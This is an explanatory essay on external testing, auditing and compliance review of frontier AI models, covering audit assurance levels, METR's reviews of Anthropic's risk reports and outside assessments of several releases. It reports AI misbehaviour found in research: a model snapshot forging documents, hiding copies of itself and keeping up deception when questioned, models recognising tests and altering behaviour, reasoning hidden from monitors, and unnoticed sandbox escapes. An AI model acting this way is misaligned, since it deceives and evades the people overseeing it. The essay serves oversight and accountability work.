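Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers say they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Several testers may also have to share one capped connection, so they run out of requests before finishing a large test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed the voluntary system. Because companies choose whether to give access, he said, testers "have to stay on their good side", which makes it hard to insist on more time.

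METR published its summary for Opus 5.5 on September 22, and its observations on Mythos 5.2 are dated the next day, which gives some idea of the pace.

More time would help only if the testers had hard enough tests. When METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from testing alone and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so. Based partly on information from Anthropic and on the general trend, it still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

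Good tests can also be very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a cyber test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Such flaws sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. The test would lose much of its value once the flaws became public.

Some assessors would rather start testing earlier than get more time just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before it is released.

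### Testing before or after safeguards

A developer can give assessors a version of the model with safeguards, a version without them, or both. Some safeguards come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and others are separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. Assessors can use the version without safeguards to measure what the model is capable of and the version with safeguards to measure what an ordinary user could get from it.

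Either test alone can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without safeguards gives useful help with 60 out of 100 dangerous requests, and its safeguards stop 95 per cent of those answers. A user of the finished product then gets help with three (60 × 0.05). An assessor who tests only the unprotected model finds the 60 but can't tell how many would reach the public. Testing only the finished product reveals just the three, so the assessor might conclude that the model can give little dangerous help, even though anyone who got past the safeguards could get all 60 answers. The difference between the two results matters most for the most capable models, because their release depends on the safeguards working.

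Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. For its own tests, it uses the less restricted Mythos to measure capability and Fable to learn what the public will experience. Reports of outside tests also need to state which version was tested. For example, AISI tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, so its results don't measure how often Fable 5.2 would misbehave for customers.

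### Test awareness

A model can sometimes recognise that it may be under test, and this can change its behaviour. It might behave better than usual and look safer than it is, or it might behave worse if it treats a simulated disaster as harmless. In either case, the assessor learns less about how it will behave with real users.

Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of test awareness in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated assessment, particularly when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered its safety assessment sound, but called the result an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

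In December 2026, AISI published much higher figures from its tests of unreleased models. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour, so the 96 per cent does not mean that Mythos 5.2 acted differently in nearly every run.

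Anthropic's measure comes closer to that question. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Outside readers need that estimate most. The figures of 13, 43 and 96 per cent come from three different methods, so they do not show how fast test awareness has grown.

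Models may also respond differently depending on who is asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the nonprofit lab Transluce, gave Claude 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers; 70 invented people with the same employers; 70 celebrities from other fields; and 70 ordinary Americans. The researchers put each person's email address, name and background where the coding tool Claude Code would normally store such details.

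Claude then did four kinds of task unrelated to the user's identity: predicting its own choices in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chance of solving hard problems, grading answers and responding to borderline harmful requests. With the well-known AI people, it was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems. It also gave grades that were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It did not refuse their requests noticeably more or less often.

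These averages are tiny, but a few people produced much larger changes. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects. In a further test of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell's identity than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

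The study concerns awareness of the user, which is not quite the same as awareness of a test, and it mostly measured what models said about themselves in short exchanges. It still matters to auditors because an assessor who logs in with her work address may give the model a clue about who she is. If she invents a user instead, she may miss behaviour that appears only with real, recognisable people.

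Reading the model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to notice either problem. Zhong and colleagues found that older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, mentioned it in 30 per cent of cases with Askell. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned it in under 3 per cent, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 per cent.

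AISI found a similar decline in what written reasoning reveals. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored were weakening, some faster than expected. In one experiment, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网, while the earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. A model that can reason this much without writing could also work out that it is being tested and leave no sign of this in its written reasoning.

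In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. A monitoring program watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of its total runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16 per cent of all its runs in the weakest one ended in an unnoticed escape (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents such monitors as a core way to stop an AI agent before it causes harm, so missed escapes are a problem for developers after a release as well as for assessors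 before it.

Researchers disagree about what to do. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the user study, replied that sampling random conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". There are also few ordinary conversations to sample before a release, apart from those of the developer's staff and any trial users.

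## What would an audit of the whole product process examine?

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so an auditor needs evidence beyond test results, such as the company's records and interviews with its staff. Brundage and colleagues have made the most developed proposal for gathering this evidence. Some of them work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might conduct such audits, so they have some interest in demand for audits, but they acknowledge that a short audit can show little.

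### The company as the subject of the audit

Under the proposal, an auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against the law, industry practice and the developer's own policies. Both tasks require access to information that the public cannot see. Someone who tests only the public version of a chatbot has not audited it by this definition, however good the tests are.

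Brundage and colleagues apply the idea to developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. An auditor would look at three parts of such a company:

- Models and systems. Besides the main product, these include smaller models, versions for particular customers, models that only staff use, and the filters and instructions around each one.
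- Computing hardware. The auditor learns how much the company has and what it uses it for, which could expose a large training run that nobody mentioned.
- Governance. She finds out who makes which decisions, how staff respond to incidents, and who wrote the documents she is reading and under what pressures.

The proposal includes all three because a company can be strong in one area and weak in another. It might protect its public chatbot well but guard its model weights poorly. A thief who copied the weights could then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had judged strong.

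Governance matters most in an audit of the product process. The auditor asks for release checklists, records of decisions and escalation logs, which list the problems staff have raised with managers. She then asks people in several teams whether launches work as these documents describe.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state which model version and safety settings each conclusion depends on. A significant change to either would downgrade the conclusion until someone had reviewed it. The makers of the homework chatbot could then no longer cite an audit from before they loosened its system instructions.

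### Four assurance levels

The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor spends more time, gets more access and accepts fewer claims without checking them. The proposal describes its cost estimates as loose and highly uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
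| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals, decision records, staff in several teams | Sloppy work, cherry-picked results, departures from policy | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
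| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, inspections at short notice, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company tells her without checking it. After three weeks of testing, she might conclude that she found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. At AAL-2, she repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model she audited is the one customers use. She also checks the company's safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe. She could then report that the company had followed its own rules for approving a particular launch.

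The top two levels are meant to catch companies that lie. The paper compares AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties, and suggests it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

In the case of the homework chatbot's unread inbox, an auditor at AAL-1 might receive an organisation chart with a name beside the inbox and have no reason to doubt it. At AAL-2, she would probably discover that the named employee had moved, if she looked at that part of the company. She would not need AAL-3, because nobody was hiding anything. Many ordinary product faults probably come from carelessness too, so the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 should matter more for them than the steps above it.

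In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon. METR's work on Mythos 5.1, with ten business days of API access and one interview, was at about AAL-1 or slightly below.

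### A compliance review from start to finish

Homewood and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose a narrower review that checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. They prefer "review" to "audit" because "audit" usually implies a more formal process and more assurance.

The reviewer first needs criteria she can check. Suppose the company has promised that a model's safety case will stay accurate after release. The paper's invented example breaks this promise into five controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent:

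- two employees have the job of monitoring the safety case;
- the engineer on call has a procedure for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting users' feedback;
- staff review the possible threats every quarter;
- the team meets to discuss the safety case after each release.

Some promises are too vague for an auditor to check. Anthropic's framework said in 2025 that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions, so it complied whether or not it asked anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest specifying when a company must consult an expert. They also describe a five-step scale for grading how well established a process is, but think this probably goes beyond a compliance review.

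Next, the reviewer gathers evidence. For the control on monitoring the safety case, she can find the names of the two responsible employees on an organisation chart and confirm from an email that a manager appointed them. She has to interview them to learn whether they do the work, and system logs may show when they last did it. Each step gives her better evidence but exposes more confidential information. In the cheapest version of the review, she would see only high-level documents such as charts and board minutes.

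She then tests a random selection of the controls. If one of the five has failed and she tests two, she has a 40 per cent chance of picking the failed one. She could easily test all five here, but a real framework could require hundreds of controls.

The last step is to decide what to publish. The company could say nothing, announce that a review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report with its plans for fixing the problems. In nuclear power, for example, the results of peer reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators are confidential, though a plant may disclose that one has happened. Confidentiality may encourage staff to speak openly, but it leaves the public unable to tell a good result from a bad one. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer could write the summary to reduce bias.

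### Why a certificate does not show that a product is sound

Companies can already buy outside audits of their management. To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company must have an AI management system that includes assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a way of correcting problems.

A SOC 2 audit, defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, produces a report rather than a certificate. In it, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

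AIUC-1, the AI Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, comes closer to examining the product because it requires technical tests of the agent as well as suitable company policies. Brundage and colleagues cite the AI Underwriting Company's work as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

Google's image generator shows how a product could have these documents and still be faulty. The team could have had a named manager, a written risk assessment and a signed approval, as a management standard requires, without anyone thinking of historical pictures. A SOC 2 report would have dealt more with the safety of customers' data than with the pictures. Tests of the product could have caught the fault, but only if they had included requests for historical scenes.

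Customers may also see little of the evidence. Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies advertise their SOC 2 or ISO 27001 status (ISO 27001 is an information security standard) but share the audit reports only under non-disclosure agreements. A buyer who sees only the advertised status does not know what the auditor examined or what weaknesses they found.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

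The closest existing practice to a process audit is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of these reports, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act against its developer's intentions and contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released it with an internal review and METR's review.

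METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about two months of work. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of Anthropic's test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide dangerous abilities. To check for misrepresentation, METR then wanted to ask employees about the same points without showing them the company's answers. This is a good auditing technique, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

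METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of Anthropic's argument. It thought the model might pursue unwanted aims without writing them down, and that Anthropic had been too confident that the model's awareness of being tested had not distorted the results. It also found that Anthropic had not explained how difficult some kinds of sabotage would be.

One of METR's questions exposed a factual error. Anthropic had said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Over successive drafts, METR's list shrank from 17 minor and six significant issues to nine minor and three significant ones, although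 METR also added some new issues.

The next two reviews were similar. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It had found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

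Both reviews relied partly on what had happened since the release. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the original report alone. An auditor working before a release has no such record, so METR might have reached a less favourable verdict if it had done the same work before the launch, when the verdict could have affected the decision to release. METR (2026) also pointed out that the May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that existed by then.

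METR's access varied in the autumn of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything from it.

Anthropic then offered METR much more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people got nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, as well as company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication.

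METR published two results of high-access work on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more useful than a complaint about reasoning, because a safety framework specifies what a company must do once a model reaches a threshold.

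Readers could not check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. In 2025 the redactions to Anthropic's report were small, and METR judged them reasonable. Deeper access lets METR reach better-founded conclusions, but the public has to take more of them on trust.

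This work looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in depth of access, but not in breadth, because METR examined a few severe risks and not the whole company. A review this narrow can miss faults in other areas. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, mentions that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. It affected the risk from chemical and biological weapons, which neither of METR's reviews of that report covered. An auditor who routinely checked whether safeguards were running might have found it sooner.

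None of METR's reviews is a full compliance review either. METR judges Anthropic's arguments about risk and only occasionally addresses whether its staff followed procedures. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues. It is unclear whether either company has published one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The blogger thought the trust should request one next time.

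### Leaks, cost, delay and too few auditors

An auditor with deep access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They propose limiting what each reviewer can see, logging every file reviewers open, and having them read the most sensitive material on site. Giving METR's staff company hardware fits this approach. Software that lets both sides run a test without revealing their secrets is less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

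An AAL-2 audit costs around $1 million, which should not deter developers as large as Google, even with the staff time it takes up. The cost is a bigger problem for small companies, because some of it stays the same however little there is to review. Homewood and colleagues recommend an internal review beforehand and a single contact person for the reviewer, but accept that the audit may still be too expensive for some companies.

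Delay is harder to avoid. OpenAI released major updates to GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks, so a three-month audit of one update would still have been under way when the next came out. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose examining slow-changing things such as governance only once or twice a year, and adding automated monitoring to the reviews at each major release. This should work well for faults like the unread inbox. It helps less with a mistake introduced by a new round of tuning, because the auditor still has to find it in the short time before that release.

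There are also too few people who can do all of this. Homewood and colleagues think the Big Four accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews but have little expertise in frontier AI, while groups like METR know frontier AI but have little expertise in compliance reviews. The obvious solution is to combine them, with one lead auditor responsible for the result. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academic researchers and accredit auditors, but they warn that demanding more audits than the profession can supply would encourage auditors to cut corners. The shortage of auditors seems the strongest of the four objections for now, because a company can buy secure laptops much faster than anyone can train an experienced auditor.

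### Ordinary failures or only severe risks?

Brundage and colleagues cover more than catastrophes. Their four categories are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. They compared these categories with the 300 most recent cases in a public database of AI incidents and found that the categories covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. One of the minor cases left out was a machine learning book with invented citations.

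By that standard, the homework chatbot's unread inbox would count because a pupil could come to serious harm, but its tendency to give full answers probably would not. Gemini's pictures of German soldiers are a borderline case. Google did not intend them, but the paper's category of unintended behaviour concerns large-scale harm, and the pictures mostly caused offence and embarrassment.

The proposal also leaves out companies that build a product on another developer's model without significantly extending what the model can do. Many makers of homework chatbots would fall into that group. According to the paper, such products need separate checks suited to their use.

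Compliance reviews cover less, because safety frameworks typically concern catastrophic risks. A reviewer could find that Google had followed its framework without looking at any of the images Gemini generated. METR's reviews are similarly narrow. In its 2025 review, METR noted that Anthropic's report was not meant to cover politically biased content, which many critics accused Gemini of producing.

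The method would work for ordinary products. Google's rule that historical pictures should be accurate could become an objective with its own controls. One employee would write test requests for historical scenes, another from outside the team would compare them with their rewritten versions, and the product manager could not launch until someone had dealt with the failures. A reviewer could check all of this in a few days. But the company would first have to put the rule in a document that the reviewer was assigned to check, and safety frameworks rarely contain such rules.

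## Has an outside assessment ever stopped or changed a release?

Outside assessors have led developers to fix faults before launch and to improve their own tests. In the best-documented cases, though, no assessor stopped a release that the developer still wanted to make. Apollo Research came closest in spring 2025, when it advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

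Anthropic hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. It gave Apollo an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Apollo ran a set of scheming tests it had published in December 2024. Each test puts the model in an invented workplace where deception would help it reach a goal. In the strongest version, Apollo told the model to pursue its goal and said that "nothing else matters". In a weaker version it only stated the goal, and in one test it gave no goal.

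Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes an extreme run at a fictional farming company. The snapshot forged a document committing the company to an animal welfare policy for ten years, with fake signatures from regulators and shareholders. It also hid copies of a model file and wrote scripts to keep restoring the policy. Apollo thought the plan would probably have failed even in its simple test environment, partly because the snapshot had set up one script incorrectly.

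Apollo concluded that the snapshot was more strategically deceptive than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic published this advice in May 2025 in the system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic said the main cause of Apollo's results was that the snapshot obeyed harmful system instructions far too readily. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary instruction to be helpful and honest, so an over-obedient model was bound to do badly. Anthropic also thought that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the real level of risk hard to judge,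 but it still called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

Anthropic's staff had seen the same obedience in their own tests. When told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, early versions tried to find a seller of weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, the staff found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system instructions. They restored it and changed the training in several other ways, because they did not think the omission was the only cause. A process auditor might have caught this mistake more directly, by comparing the datasets the engineers planned to use with the ones they used.

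Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had already observed in the same snapshot. This is probably true, since the card describes the same fault in several internal tests. But Anthropic gave no dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the repair had begun before Apollo reported, or whether Apollo's warning made it more urgent. Apollo couldn't judge this either, because it did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or which safeguards the company planned to add.

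Anthropic released the model without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied on similar scenarios of its own, and believed that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models. After the release, Apollo compared the final version with the snapshot, with Anthropic's permission. When Apollo gave the model only a goal, or no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the snapshot, though still more than any Claude Sonnet model. When Apollo pushed the model hard towards a goal, the results did not change significantly overall, improving on four of the seven tests and worsening on three. Anthropic had therefore fixed only part of what had alarmed Apollo.

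Apollo has since become less sure of its advice and now describes it as a "soft recommendation" against deploying that snapshot without further investigation and safety training. By that description, Anthropic more or less followed the advice, since it investigated, trained the model further and released a different version.

Outside testers also contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic used the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Several outside red teams had told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic's own results also supported stricter safeguards, so it may well have made the same choice without the outside testers.

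### Weaknesses in ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and act for users on websites where they have logged in. British and American government testers found two kinds of weaknesses in it, some before the release and some after.

Before the release, the UK's AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop the agent from helping with biological weapons. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven universal attacks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards for many different harmful requests. All seven also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on the day of the release, reports that the company had fixed all of them and would send AISI the updated system for more testing. AISI had some help that a criminal would not have, such as access to OpenAI's internal policy text and the reasoning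 of the programs that monitor the model.

Sixteen experienced outside red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety also made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before the launch, OpenAI either fixed the fault behind each of the 16 or decided after a manual review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, spent 40 hours on the product and found three weaknesses, each of which let an attack past some layers of defence but not all.

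The American testers at CAISI also had early access, which helped them understand how the system worked, but they found two security flaws by attacking the product after its release. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that the company fixed both flaws within one business day.

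The fourth condition for prevention, that the developer would not have fixed the fault anyway, seems more likely to be met here than for Opus 4. OpenAI's staff had missed the flaws CAISI found, which were already in a released product. OpenAI describes those flaws as novel and does not suggest that it already knew about them or about AISI's seven attacks. Still, OpenAI's three campaigns to test its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours in total, so another tester might eventually have found some of the seven.

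Almost all of these details come from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short US government statement, confirms that the work led to "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details.

AISI's work began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports during this period, and some of the repairs changed the product's configuration rather than the model. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work like this can be more useful than one-off evaluations before a release. This seems right, because AISI could attack the repaired version to see whether the repair worked.

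### Recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and retrain them. OpenAI cannot fix a copy on someone else's computer, so most of the benefit of an outside review has to come before release.

OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model as a malicious user might, removing its tendency to refuse and training it further in biology and hacking. They then tested whether the retrained model reached the "High" danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed this method. They read a draft paper and details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour.

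OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the reviewers and acted on 11 of them, so it left the other 11. The reviewers had marked 12 as highly urgent, of which OpenAI acted on nine and declined three:

- Giving the model several attempts at every test and keeping the best one. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little from repeating it everywhere.
- Dropping ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, from the danger thresholds. OpenAI thought the test measured something that its other tests missed.
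- Comparing how open and closed models refuse requests. OpenAI expected to learn little, because its closed models had rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used.

METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It wrote that OpenAI reported adopting nine of these, but the figures in METR's own table add up to eight. The counts of urgent recommendations are also hard to reconcile. METR marked six of its 17 as urgent, so the other six of the 12 urgent recommendations would have to come from the other reviewers, who seem to have made only five recommendations in total. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or used different urgency labels.

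METR considered five of its six urgent requests fulfilled. The sixth was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had measured the model, but not whether those measurements should have led to a different classification.

OpenAI had also set narrow limits on the review. The reviewers could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

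Within those limits, the review improved OpenAI's evidence. For example, METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, which mattered a lot because OpenAI's earlier o3 model had already beaten the expert standard on the other three biology tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated models' abilities, and OpenAI retested them all on a corrected version. If anything, the correction made the release easier to justify. OpenAI concluded that even the maliciously trained model stayed below High, and nothing in either account suggests that OpenAI would have decided differently without the reviewers.

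### Microsoft's review of Recall

In May 2024, Microsoft unveiled Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that the user can search them later. Security researchers soon criticised it, partly because malware or another person might access the screenshots (Help Net Security, *Microsoft revised the controversial Copilot+ Recall feature*). Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2024) thought the company appeared to have developed Recall without any security review.

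Microsoft planned to release a preview of Recall on 18 June. Before that date, it announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on. Users would also have to prove their identity before searching, and Microsoft added more encryption. In late September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explained the security design and still described the feature as "coming".

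By then, Microsoft had also commissioned an outside review. CRN's *Microsoft AI PC Recall Feature Gets Security Update* lists months of design reviews and simulated attacks by an internal team, a separate design review and simulated attack by an unnamed outside vendor, and an assessment of the feature's wider effects. Microsoft's announcement did not include the vendor's findings, so it does not show whether the vendor found serious faults.

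The order of events suggests that public critics did more to change Recall than the vendor Microsoft hired. By June, the critics had already pushed Microsoft to make the feature optional and add protections. But the public embarrassment gave Microsoft a strong reason to take the vendor seriously, so the vendor may have had more influence than it would have before May.

The dispute over Recall continued after the review. Almost two years after first attacking the feature, a researcher reported another weakness to Microsoft, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim*. Microsoft closed the report as "Not a Vulnerability" because Recall was behaving as designed. Checking whether a product matches its design cannot settle what the design should protect against.

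### Delays and restrictions in 2026

Two of the clearest delays of 2026 came from inside the companies. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

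On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its newest model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) notes that SecureBio and Accenture now have employee-like access at Anthropic, as METR does. They may have contributed to the decision, but Amodei did not credit them with finding the problem.

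The US government has restricted a release more directly than any assessor. In June, it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government approving access "customer by customer" during that period. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to talks with two White House offices that were worried about cyber security, and calls it the first of its kind. The reported reason was a general fear that a capable model could be misused, not a fault that testers had found in GPT-5.6. The episode is therefore better evidence of the government's influence over OpenAI than of what an assessment can do.

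Outside testers found specific problems in two other OpenAI models. AISI found a universal jailbreak (also called a universal attack) in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that other outside red teams had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. AISI could not properly test that version itself, which Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticizes. Apollo had been in a similar position with Opus 4. If the assessor who found a fault retested the final version, it would usually take much less time than the original search, and customers would learn whether the repair worked.

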